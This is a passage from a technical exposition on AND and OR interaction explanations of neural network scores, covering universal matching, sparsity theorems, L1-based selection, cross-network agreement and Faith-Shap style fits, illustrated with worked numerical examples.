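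Chen and colleagues prove that this formula satisfies the condition by checking four cases. They also note that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped, which suggests a shorter proof. Let w(U) = v(N) − v(N∖U) be the drop in v from masking the variables in U. Masking U removes only the OR effects of the non-empty sets inside U, since any other set still has an unmasked variable. So w(U) is the sum of those effects. This is the AND condition with w in place of v, which has exactly one solution by the proof above. Applying the AND formula to w gives the OR formula, because the constant v(N) cancels.

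In the running example, masking a, b or c alone loses 5, 5 or 2, respectively, and these losses are the single OR effects. Masking a and b together loses 6, while their separate losses add up to 10, so the pair's OR effect is 6 − 10 = −4. Masking a and c together loses 5, while their separate losses add up to 7, so that pair's effect is −2. The same calculation gives −2 for b and c. Masking all three loses 6, and the six effects above add up to 5 + 5 + 2 − 4 − 2 − 2 = 4, so the third-order effect is 6 − 4 = 2.

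| Set | ∅ | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND effect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OR effect | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The OR effects also reproduce all eight scores:

| Variables present | OR effects that count | g | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 5 − 4 − 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 5 − 4 − 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 | 0 | 0 |
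| a, b | 5 + 5 − 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a, c | 5 + 2 − 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c | 5 + 2 − 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 5 + 5 + 2 − 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 | 6 | 6 |

Both explanations are exact, but the AND version needs four terms and the OR version needs seven. They also give opposite signs to the joint effect of a and b. The AND effect is 2, the second difference with c masked. The OR effect is −4, the negative of the second difference with c present. For two variables that raise the score, a negative OR effect therefore means that they reinforce each other, and a positive one means that they overlap. These meanings are reversed for variables that lower the score, so the OR effect of −3 for "boring" and "disappointing" means that they overlap.

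The number of terms differs because each OR effect combines many AND effects. Ren and colleagues prove that the joint effect of a set, measured while other variables are present, equals the sum of its own AND effect and the AND effects it forms with any of those variables. The OR effect of a set is therefore the sum of all AND effects whose sets contain it, with the sign reversed if the set has an even number of variables. The third-order AND effect, which is 2, is included in all seven OR effects, so c has an OR effect of 2 although it has no effect alone.

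Terms other than AND and OR can also match the model on every masked input. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026), which studies how three resources affect an AI agent's results, averages each pair's second difference over the cases where the third resource is absent and present. For a and b, this average would be 3. The pair averages, the corresponding averages for single resources and the full set, and the score for the empty set together determine all eight scores. Other families of terms can do the same, including the Fourier terms used in a later section. An analyst can also mix AND and OR terms, as the next section explains.

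### Why an exact match is no evidence about the network

Neither proof used any fact about neural networks, so the scores could have been any 2^n numbers. *GRALIS* (2026), a paper on attribution methods, states the AND formula and its inverse for every set function, meaning any rule that assigns a number to each subset of N.

Suppose the scores are the first eight digits of π: 3 with everything masked, 1, 4 and 1 for a, b and c alone, 5, 9 and 2 for the pairs ab, ac and bc, and 6 for the full input. The formula gives a constant of 3, single effects of −2, 1 and −2, pair effects of 3, 10 and 0, and a third-order effect of −7. With a and c present, these add up to 3 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 9, which matches the score for ac, and the other seven sums match too. The explanation satisfies the matching condition exactly and includes a strong interaction between a and c, although no network produced the scores.

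*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) makes the same point using matrices. A table of zeros and ones records which AND effects count on which masked inputs, and it is the same for every network and input. This table alone guarantees that exactly one set of effects matches the network's scores on every masked input. The paper also describes how interactions change during training, starting from a randomly initialized network that already has interactions of many orders. The explanation matches the network's scores exactly at every stage, including before training.

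An exact explanation also can't predict a score that the analyst hasn't measured. In the running example, the seven scores for inputs with something masked determine every effect except I(abc). The score on the unmasked input is 4 + I(abc), which can be any number. The analyst has to measure that score to find I(abc), so the explanation matches it automatically. The eight effects contain the same information as the eight scores.

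The scores can also contain random error, for example when each is an average over random replacement values. Chen and colleagues prove that if these errors are independent with variance σ², the error in an interaction of order k has variance 2^k·σ². A standard error of 0.1 in each score becomes 0.2 for a pair interaction and 3.2 for an interaction of order ten. The effects still sum exactly to the measured scores, errors included, so the match is perfect even if the high-order terms are mostly noise.

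Some of the literature claims more for the match than this. Ren and colleagues conclude in their theorem that the resulting graph of interactions "faithfully encodes the inference logic of the DNN". They prove that g equals v on every masked input, which would hold even if v's values were arbitrary numbers, such as the digits of π.

The name universal matching also refers to two claims. One is the identity just described, which uses all 2^n terms. The other is that a small number of terms approximates all 2^n scores, which can be false and so is informative about the network. Chen and colleagues use the name for both, in separate theorems. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) argue in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* that interactions are primitive inference patterns of the network, based on both the match and the small number of terms. The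 exact match is an identity, so it adds nothing to that argument, and the evidence has to come from how few terms are enough to approximate the scores.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that universal matching is "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness. They give a function of five variables that has two exact explanations, one with four terms and one with six. They therefore look for interactions that several networks share. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible way to represent what a network has learned, and they describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto a space of interactions.

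### What the condition is still good for

The condition determines the effects once the analyst has chosen the type of interaction. Two analysts who use the same variables, score, masking and type will get the same 2^n effects unless someone makes a mistake. Without the condition, an analyst who preferred a pair effect of 3 for a and b could report it as an AND effect. The condition also exposes errors such as the misprint in Li and Zhang's formula, which would make the predicted score equal the constant for every masked input.

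The condition also excludes explanations that sum to the model's score on the unmasked input but are wrong on some masked inputs. The additive explanation in the first section summed to 6 but was wrong on five masked inputs. Shapley values, an attribution method discussed later, also generally fail the condition. Explanations with interactions can fail it too. Suppose an analyst correctly gives 1 to a and 1 to b, but gives the pair 4 and omits the third-order effect. These terms sum to 6 and match seven of the eight scores, for an R² over masks of 0.87. The one error is on the input that keeps only a and b, where g is 6 and v is 4, because the explanation leaves out the dependence of part of the joint effect on c.

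A mismatch also helps locate the mistake. If an AND explanation matches the network on every smaller set inside T but not on T, the effect assigned to T must be wrong, because the matches on the smaller sets already determine all the other effects inside T. In the last example, the wrong effect is the one assigned to the pair ab.

An identity can be useful even though it proves nothing about the network. In the running example, the AND effects make it clear that c matters only when both a and b are present, which isn't obvious from the table of scores. Every AND effect involving c is zero except the third-order one. Those zeros are information about the scores, because eight arbitrary numbers would rarely produce them. They also depend on the type of interaction, since only the constant is zero among the OR effects.

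### The cost of an exact explanation

An exact explanation requires the model's score on every masked input. The effect of the full set uses all 2^n scores, each with a weight of 1 or −1, so it can't be computed if any score is missing. The table shows how 2^n grows with n and how long the scoring would take at 1,000 masked inputs per second.

| Variables | Masked inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
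| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

Converting the scores into effects takes comparatively little computation. A program that processes one variable at a time needs n·2^(n−1) subtractions, or about 10 million for 20 variables. But for 30 variables it would have to list a billion effects.

Finding only the low-order AND effects takes far fewer scores. With 30 variables, finding all the single and pair effects takes 466 scores, one for each input that keeps at most two variables. But those effects are guaranteed to match the network only on the same 466 inputs, which have almost everything masked. For OR effects, the corresponding 466 inputs have at most two variables masked, so the guaranteed match is on inputs close to the original.

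Published experiments therefore use few variables. Chen and colleagues chose 8 to 10 per input in their main experiments. For a pair of sentiment classifiers, they report an average of 45 seconds per sentence, which includes dividing the scores between AND and OR terms. Zhang and colleagues began one image experiment with 25 blocks of a network's internal feature map. They considered the 2^25 (about 34 million) masked versions intractable, so they merged neighbouring blocks to get 13 variables, which have 8,192 masked versions.

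Chen and colleagues instead left the remaining words unmasked as a fixed background, which changes the effects. If an analyst of the running example masks only a and b and always keeps c, the interaction between a and b is 4, the sum of the pair's own effect of 2 and the third-order effect of 2. A reader of the explanation can't tell that half of this interaction depends on c. With a larger background, each reported effect also includes all the effects that its variables form with the background words.

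The matching condition then also covers fewer inputs. For one of their language tasks, Chen and colleagues gave the network at least 30 words and selected 10 as variables. An exact match on the 1,024 masked inputs these produce covers at most about one in a million of the masked versions of the whole passage. They say that faithfulness in this setting concerns only the selected variables, not everything the network does with the input.

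## Selecting a small set of AND and OR interactions

Any 2^n scores can be explained exactly with 2^n terms, so a match is informative only if the explanation is much shorter. If 30 interactions predict a network's scores on all 1,024 masked versions of a ten-variable input, the scores have a regularity that arbitrary numbers would almost never have. The eight scores in the running example need only four non-zero AND effects, whereas the digits of π needed seven.

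Papers on this subject call interactions sparse either when few effects exceed some chosen size or when a few effects are enough to predict all the scores closely. An explanation can meet the first definition but not the second. Suppose an analyst keeps 50 of 1,024 effects and drops the other 974, each just under 5 percent of the largest. If the dropped effects all have the same sign, leaving them out shifts the prediction for the unmasked input by almost 49 times the largest effect. Real effects have mixed signs and most are much smaller, but the analyst can find out how much the dropped ones matter only by comparing the predictions with the scores.

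### A theorem about the number of large effects

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give conditions under which they say a network has few large AND effects. (The lead author is Qihan Ren. Jie Ren led the earlier papers on learned baselines and on AND effects.) Let u(S) = v(S) − v(∅) be the change in score from restoring the variables in S, and let ū(m) be the average of u(S) over all sets of m variables. The conditions are:

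- for some M smaller than n, every AND effect of order above M is zero;
- the average score never falls as more variables are kept, so ū(m′) ≤ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m;
- the average score falls no faster than a polynomial under masking, so ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) for some positive constant p.

Keeping half of the variables preserves at least half of the average gain in score if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2.

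The proof starts from the sum of all effects of order k, written A_k. An effect of order k counts on a fraction C(m,k)/C(n,k) of the sets with m variables, so

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A_k.

In the running example, A_1, A_2 and A_3 are all 2. The formula gives ū(2) = (2/3)·2 + (1/3)·2 = 2, which is the average of the scores 4, 1 and 1. The second and third conditions keep every ū(m) between 0 and n^p·ū(1). From these limits, Ren and colleagues derive that A_k is at most on the order of n^(p+δ)·ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the network.

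A small sum doesn't imply few large effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Let η_k be the fraction of the total strength that survives this cancellation, so that the absolute values of the order-k effects add up to |A_k|/η_k. At most |A_k|/(τη_k) of them can then have size τ or more. The number of large effects of order k, R_k, therefore satisfies

R_k ≤ |A_k| / (τη_k), which is of the order of n^(p+δ) · ū(1) / (τη_k).

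This bound can be far below the number of possible interactions. Thirty variables have 142,506 sets of size five, but if δ is zero and ū(1)/(τη_k) is 10, the bound is 10 × 30^1.2, or roughly 590. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* restates the result for all orders together, putting the total on the order of n^ξ/τ, where ξ is usually between 1.9 and 2.2 in practice.

The theorem covers only the first sense of sparsity. It limits how many effects are large, but the small ones could still add up to a large error. Chen and colleagues nevertheless state as a corollary that a few interactions approximate the score on every masked input. Ren and colleagues argue that most effects below the threshold are zero, because a network is unlikely to be tuned so finely that 2^|S| scores almost cancel. This is unconvincing, since exact cancellation in a continuous function would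 need even finer tuning. Their plots are better evidence, because they show that effects below the threshold shrank roughly exponentially when ranked by size, on networks for tables, images and three-dimensional shapes.

### How much the conditions assume

The first condition is stronger when M is smaller. With 30 variables and M = 3, it allows at most 4,526 non-zero effects out of more than a billion, so imposing it assumes most of the sparsity that the theorem is meant to explain. Ren and colleagues used ten variables and M = 9 in their comparison with real networks. With these values, the condition excludes only one of 1,024 sets, so the theorem's sparsity result depends almost entirely on the other two conditions.

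Those conditions may not be enough. Consider an invented function of ten variables whose score depends only on how many of them remain:

| Variables kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1.315 | 2 | 3.315 | 4 | 4.675 | 6 | 7.315 | 8 | 9.315 | 10 |

The scores never fall as variables are restored, and the third condition holds with p = 1.4. The AND effects of orders one to eight are 1.315, −0.63, 1.26, −2.52, 4.40, −6.24, 6.72 and −4.48, and those of orders nine and ten are zero, so the first condition also holds. Yet 1,012 of the 1,023 non-empty sets have effects that exceed 5 percent of the largest effect in absolute value.

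The function is consistent with the theorem because δ is so large here that the bound exceeds the number of possible sets. Ren and colleagues give a limit on δ, but it becomes looser when the sums for different orders cancel, as they do in this function. The three conditions therefore guarantee few large effects only if δ is also small.

The function also shows that the second kind of sparsity can occur without the first. Giving each variable an effect of 1, with no interactions, predicts every score to within 0.325, about 3 percent of the range. The alternating sums turn these small departures from a straight line into large high-order effects, just as they amplify random errors in the scores. Although the function is nearly additive, an analyst who requires an exact match would report over a thousand interactions.

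The conditions are not necessary either. In the running example, the effect of all three variables is 2, so the first condition fails for every M below 3, yet half of the eight AND effects are zero.

### Checks on real networks

Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using the first 1,000 sentences of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each model predicted the next word. The researchers chose ten meaningful words per sentence as variables, left the other words in place, and counted an AND effect as large if it exceeded 5 percent of the largest for that sentence.

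| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the average score never fell as words returned | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Average number of large effects in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average number of large effects in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The measured values of p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. Even where the second condition failed, on average fewer than 8 percent of the 1,024 effects were large. Sparsity therefore seems more common in these models than the theorem accounts for.

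The bound was also above the observed count on average. The low count is informative, but the fact that it falls below the bound is weak support for the theorem. The bound is the total strength of the order-k effects, |A_k|/η_k, divided by τ. Any set of numbers with that total strength has at most this many members stronger than τ, whether or not the numbers come from a network.

Two choices in the experiment made a low count more likely. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences where masking all ten words lowered the score by less than a preset amount between 1 and 3, depending on the model. If masking barely changes the score, the average score is less likely to rise steadily as words are restored. Before counting, they also adjusted the score of each masked input by up to 4 percent of |v(N) − v(∅)| to remove what they regard as noise. In the ten-variable function above, an adjustment of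 that size could reduce the number of large effects from 1,012 to ten. The counts therefore describe close approximations of the network's scores.

To check the first condition, Ren and colleagues plotted the average strength of interactions by order, after making the same kind of adjustment and separating OR interactions from AND interactions. High-order interactions were usually close to zero. The theorem, however, concerns an explanation with AND effects only, where an OR relationship among many variables, such as recognizing the sky from any one of several blue patches, turns into AND effects of many orders. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this exception and suggest treating such a pattern as one concept and removing it first.

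They list other exceptions, including random noise and periodic functions. In one test, they trained a small network to decide whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The network classified its 1,000 training strings perfectly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. The answer depends on every digit, so a partly masked string gives little information about it. Sparsity therefore depends on the network and the task, so an analyst has to check for it.

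Training can also affect how plausible the first condition is. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports that networks first lose their medium- and high-order interactions, then learn interactions of increasing order. The второй phase began around when the gap between training and test loss started to grow, which is a sign of overfitting. The assumption that high-order effects are absent is therefore least likely to hold in overfitted networks, which are among those that most need an explanation.

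Ren and colleagues suggest checking the second and third conditions by estimating ū(m) from a sample of masked inputs of each size, which takes far fewer than 2^n scores. Their method has no such shortcut for the first condition.

### Splitting the scores between AND and OR terms

To shorten an explanation further, Li and Zhang let AND and OR interactions share the work. They split each score into two parts,

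v_and(S) = ½v(S) + γ(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − γ(S),

where γ(S) can be any number. The AND formula then gives the effects for the first part, and the OR formula gives those for the second. Each set of effects matches its own part exactly, and the parts add up to v(S). Every choice of the 2^n values of γ therefore gives another exact explanation.

Li and Zhang choose the split that minimizes the sum of absolute effects:

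minimize Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)|.

Minimizing the number of non-zero effects would be more direct, but it requires a hard search over combinations of terms. Minimizing the sum of the effects' absolute values is easier and tends to set many of them to zero. Statisticians call this kind of penalty the lasso, or L1, penalty.

For the sentence with "boring" and "disappointing", the absolute effects add up to 9 in the AND explanation and to 3 in the OR explanation, so the procedure chooses the single OR effect.

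Li and Zhang then let the explanation miss each score slightly. They suggest a maximum error of 0.05·|v(N) − v(∅)| per masked input and choose the errors together with γ to make the total as small as possible. Chen and colleagues use a stricter limit of 0.02. In the running example, 5 percent of the difference is 0.3, and eight errors of that size would still leave an R² over masks of at least 0.97.

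The allowance can remove noise, but it also tends to shrink real effects, because the procedure cannot distinguish the two and uses the allowance wherever it lowers the total. In the running example, the scores contain no noise, yet reducing the third-order effect from 2 to 1.7 lowers the total from 6 to 5.7 and introduces an error of 0.3 on the unmasked input.

The last step is to drop the small effects. Chen et al. and Ren et al. both keep effects larger than 5 percent of the largest effect for the input. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* sets the threshold at 3 percent of the average of |v(N) − v(∅)| over many inputs. These rules can give different numbers of interactions for the same network. Neither rule limits the prediction error, because the error allowance applies before this step. The analyst therefore needs to recalculate g(S) from the remaining effects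 and compare it with the original v(S), not with the adjusted scores.

### Different explanations for the same scores

Chen and colleagues illustrate the freedom to choose a split with a function of five variables, each 0 or 1:

f = (x1 AND x2 AND x3) + (x2 AND x3) + (x3 AND x4) + (x4 OR x5).

One exact explanation has three AND effects and one OR effect, each equal to 1. Another replaces the OR term with x4 + x5 − x4·x5, so its AND effects are 1 for {x1, x2, x3}, {x2, x3}, {x3, x4}, {x4} and {x5}, and −1 for {x4, x5}. Both give the correct value for all 32 combinations of inputs, so we can't use the matching condition to choose between them.

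The penalty favors the mixed explanation in this case, because its absolute effects add up to 4, compared with 6 for the AND explanation. No exact explanation can have a total below 4, since the effects must add up to f = 4 when all the variables are 1. Only the mixed explanation reaches this minimum. An explanation with a total of 4 can't contain negative effects, and because f is 0 when x1, x2 or x3 is the only variable present, the only possible OR term is the one for x4 and x5. The five-variable function therefore shows that matching f isn't enough to single out one explanation, but it doesn't show that the penalty fails.

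The running example does. Its four AND effects are 1 for a, 1 for b, 2 for the pair ab and 2 for all three variables, so their total is 6. The same scores also follow from an OR effect of 1 for a and b, an AND effect of 3 for the pair, and an AND effect of 2 for all three:

| Variables present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR effect of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
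| AND effect of a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AND effect of a, b and c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

This explanation has three terms instead of four, but its total is also 6. Any weighted average of the two explanations is exact and has the same total, though it has five terms. So the penalty is the same for a joint effect of 2, 3 or any value in between.

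On the unmasked input, the effects in an exact explanation add up to v(N), so their absolute values must add up to at least |v(N)|. Every exact explanation whose effects all have the same sign reaches this minimum, however many terms it has. These explanations therefore tie, and the penalty doesn't favour the shortest one.

Chen and colleagues found that results also vary in practice. They used BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and ran the selection twice, starting from different random values of γ. They then compared the two runs' 100 strongest AND interactions, and did the same for the 100 strongest OR interactions.

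| | Shared AND interactions | Shared OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Chen and colleagues summarize this as an overlap of only 21 percent, the highest of the four figures. With ten variables, two random selections of 100 from the 1,024 possible sets would share 9.8 percent on average, so the AND interactions of the smaller model overlapped barely more than they would by chance. Part of the disagreement may come from the length of the lists. Ren and colleagues typically found 30 to 50 large AND effects in their language models, and if BERT is similar, many of the 100 interactions were weak and their rank means little. However, Chen and colleagues also show differences among the top five interactions for one sentence.

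They attribute the disagreement to local minima, which are splits that no small change can improve, although a better split may exist elsewhere. This explanation is incomplete. Each effect is a fixed sum of scores and γ values, so the total of absolute effects is a convex function of γ, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Two runs can therefore end in different places only if several splits tie for the lowest total or if at least one run stopped before reaching it. A run that stopped early could leave a lot of noise, because Chen and colleagues drew the starting values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This initially adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5.7 to a fifth-order effect.

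Li and Zhang start from γ = 0, which makes the result repeatable, but the choice among tied explanations is still arbitrary. It is more informative to find the lowest total by linear programming and then calculate the smallest and largest values that each effect can take without raising that total. In the running example, the AND effect of a and b ranges from 2 to 3 and the OR effect from 0 to 1, while the third-order effect is always 2. The analyst can then report the third-order effect with more confidence than the others, at least among explanations built from AND and OR terms with the lowest total.

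### Interactions shared by several networks

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to explain several networks together and favour interactions that appear in all of them. For each set of variables, they take the largest absolute effect across the networks, then minimize the sum of these values. For example, if two networks each have an effect of 2, the effects add 2 to the sum when they belong to the same pair of variables and 4 when they belong to different pairs.

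Under this objective, once one network has a strong interaction, another can have any weaker effect for the same set without penalty, which can fill its explanation with unnecessary terms. Chen and colleagues therefore add the sum of all absolute effects, multiplied by α, which is between 0 and 1. They also encourage the networks to use similar splits by giving them a common γ plus a limited individual correction. When they raised α, the networks shared fewer interactions, but the sparsity of the explanations changed little.

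Chen and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base and BERT-large with film reviews, on LLaMA and OPT-1.3B with SQuAD, and on two image networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, recognizing the handwritten digit 3. The networks in each pair shared more of their strongest interactions with the new method than with separate selection. Most of the gains are reported as curves, but the paper gives numbers for one film review, on which the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions with the new method and 16 with separate selection. Two random sets of 50 from the 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions would share about one.

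The gain was larger for the BERT models than for the two larger language models, whose separately selected interactions were already more alike. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones. This is consistent with errors growing with order, but networks may also learn the same simple patterns and differ in the complex ones.

The method itself produces some of the agreement, because its objective penalizes shared interactions less. The 16 that the BERT models shared when interactions were selected separately for each model are better evidence of a real similarity, because that procedure did not favour agreement. The other nine show only that the two networks can be described in more similar terms.

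Chen and colleagues regard an interaction as a faithful concept if it can be extracted consistently from different networks trained for the same task. Such agreement makes some errors less likely. For example, random noise in the scores would seldom produce the same strong interaction in two networks. But a faithful explanation of one network must reflect what that network learned, even if the others did not learn it. Suppose one of two medical classifiers relies on the combination of a shadow on the lung and a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. An auditor would want to know about this interaction precisely because the other classifier doesn't have it.

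Two networks trained on the same data can also share an interaction because they learned the same accidental correlation or because they react similarly to the same unnatural masks. The interaction might then describe both networks correctly, but we would learn little about the task from it.

The choice of companion can also change a network's explanation even when the network's scores stay the same. Suppose the first network is the running example and the second scores 1 whenever a or b is present and 0 otherwise. The simplest explanation of the second network is an OR effect of 1. For any positive α, the joint objective then selects the three-term explanation of the first network, which contains the same OR effect. If the second network instead scores 1 whenever a is present, the joint objective switches to the four AND effects, because the two networks now share the single effect of a.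 As a result, the joint effect of a and b in the first network changes from 3 to 2.

Interactions shared across networks are most useful for claims about what networks tend to learn from a task. When explaining one network, an analyst can use agreement with other networks to help identify noise or break ties, but should still report strong interactions that the other networks lack and name the networks used for comparison.

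### Evidence from language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models mainly by explaining the score of a single next word. For example, Chen and colleagues used the log-odds of the word to which the model gave the highest probability. They also compared LLaMA with Aquila-7B and found that these models' interactions were much more alike than those of the two BERT models. They suggest that larger models are better at discarding incorrect interactions during training, but the comparison alone can't confirm this because the BERT models also differ from the others in task and training.

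Their best evidence that a few terms are enough comes from 15-token film reviews, with every token treated as a variable. They compared BERT-base's scores on all 32,768 masked versions of each review with the predictions from the strong interactions alone, and their plot shows a close fit. This tests the second kind of sparsity directly. However, a plot is harder to compare across methods than an R² over masks, and 15 tokens is still a short input.

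Chen and colleagues also report a number that they call matching precision. For the k strongest interactions, let B be the sum of their absolute effects. As printed, the measure is

B / (B + |v(N) − v(∅) − B|).

Matching precision depends only on the unmasked and fully masked inputs, so it can't detect errors on any other masked input. It can also be low for an exact explanation, because it uses the absolute values of the effects, while a prediction uses their signed values. The seven OR effects in the running example reproduce every score, but their absolute values add up to 22, so their matching precision is only 22/(22 + 16), or 0.58.

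*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses interactions to explain how a language model's output changes when the prompt changes. Its exact matching theorem can't show that a short list of interactions explains the change. If the selection procedure gives different interactions for the same prompt on different runs, a difference between two prompts' interactions might come from the procedure rather than the model. Repeating the selection for each prompt would show how much the interactions vary between runs.

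Kang and colleagues' 2025 results for SPEX, such as the R² of 0.87 on HotpotQA, show more clearly that a limited set of interactions can predict a language model's scores well on inputs too long for anyone to score every masked version. SPEX uses sparse Fourier terms instead of AND and OR effects, so these results don't validate the selection procedure described here.

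## Fitting an explanation of limited order

The selection procedure in the last section allows effects of every order and uses a penalty to remove most of them. An analyst can instead set a limit ℓ on the order in advance and look for the explanation within that limit whose predictions are closest to the network's scores. Faithfulness then means a small prediction error, since an exact match is usually impossible.

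Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the task as a weighted regression over masked inputs:

minimize Σ_S μ(S)·(v(S) − g(S))², where g(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ ℓ} e(T).

The first sum runs over all 2^n masked inputs, and μ(S) is the weight on the error at S. Each term e(T) is added only when all the variables in T are present, like an AND effect. With 20 variables and ℓ = 2, 211 terms are used to predict 1,048,576 scores. Reducing the error on some masks usually increases it on others, and the weights determine which masks take priority. The weights make no difference when ℓ = n, because the AND effects then bring every error to zero.

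### How the weights affect the fit

The simplest choice is to weight all masks equally. Tsai and colleagues call the resulting terms the Faith-Banzhaf index, after the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power. In an additive fit (ℓ = 1), each variable's term is the average change in score from adding that variable, taken over all masks of the others. In the running example, adding a raises the score by 1, 3, 1 or 5, depending on which of b and c are present, so its term is 2.5. The terms for b and c are 2.5 and 0.5. A constant of −1 then makes the average prediction equal the average score.

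| Variables present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model score v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Additive fit g | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Error v − g | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |

The squared errors add up to 6, so R² over masks is 1 − 6/31.5, or 0.81. No other additive explanation has a higher R², because R² also weights all masks equally. However, the largest error is on the unmasked input, which is the one the analyst set out to explain.

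Faith-Shap avoids that error by requiring exact predictions on the unmasked and fully masked inputs, which amounts to giving them infinite weight. A mask that leaves k of the n variables gets a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [C(n,k) · k · (n − k)].

This weighting favours masks that leave very few or very many variables present. With ten variables, 20 of the 1,022 partly masked inputs have only one variable present or only one masked. They receive 39 percent of the weight, compared with 2 percent under equal weighting. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other fit of this kind satisfies both efficiency and three further axioms, which the next section explains. For ℓ = 1, the terms are the Shapley values that SHAP estimates.

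A third option is to keep each variable independently with probability p, so that μ(S) = p^|S| · (1 − p)^(n−|S|). FIxLIP (2025), which explains how vision-language encoders such as CLIP score the match between an image and a caption, uses these weights and includes terms of order two. Setting p to 0.5 gives Faith-Banzhaf, and a higher p shifts the weight towards lightly masked inputs, which are usually closer to the training data. Independent masking also saves computation in these encoders, because the image and the caption pass through separate networks. An analyst who encodes 100 masked images and 100 masked captions can combine them into 10,000 scores. Tsai and colleagues prove that, under independent masking, a variable with no influence on the score gets no effects.

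The choice makes a large difference to the additive fit in the running example:

| Weights | Constant | a | b | c | Error, nothing masked | Error, everything masked | R² over masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Independent, p = 0.9 | −4.54 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 1.62 | 0.08 | 4.54 | −0.02 |

The last explanation is within about 0.5 of the network's score whenever at most one variable is masked. Its R² is 0.96 when the masks are weighted as in the fit, but −0.02 when they are weighted equally. An explanation that describes the network well near the original input can therefore have an R² near zero on random masks, so an R² is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of masks. Someone who wants to know what happens when a document loses a word or two should fit and test the explanation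 on masks that hide only a few words.

### Explanations of order two

Allowing pairs considerably reduces the errors in the running example. The table compares the two order-two fits with the exact AND effects and with a version of those effects that drops the third-order one.

| | Constant | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc | Largest error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact AND effects | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
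| Same, without abc | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 0.87 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1/3 | 0.98 |

Faith-Banzhaf misses every score by exactly 0.25. The alternating sum for the third-order effect is 2 for the network and 0 for any function of order two, so the eight errors, combined with the same alternating signs, must add up to 2. The sum of their squares is smallest when each error has size 2/8. Faith-Shap allows no error on the unmasked and fully masked inputs, so the other six signed errors must add up to 2, and each has size 2/6.

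The fitted terms differ from the AND effects even where both explanations have a term. Tsai and colleagues show that each fitted term equals its AND effect plus a weighted sum of the omitted higher-order effects that contain it. Here the pairs ac and bc have AND effects of zero, but each gets a fitted term of 1 because the fit assigns them part of the missing effect of all three variables. The Faith-Banzhaf term for c is 0.5 at order one, −0.5 at order two and 0 in the exact explanation. Adding c never lowers the score in this example, so the −0.5 could mislead a reader. The terms of a limited explanation predict well together, but an analyst who interprets one of them separately should check whether it keeps its sign when ℓ changes.

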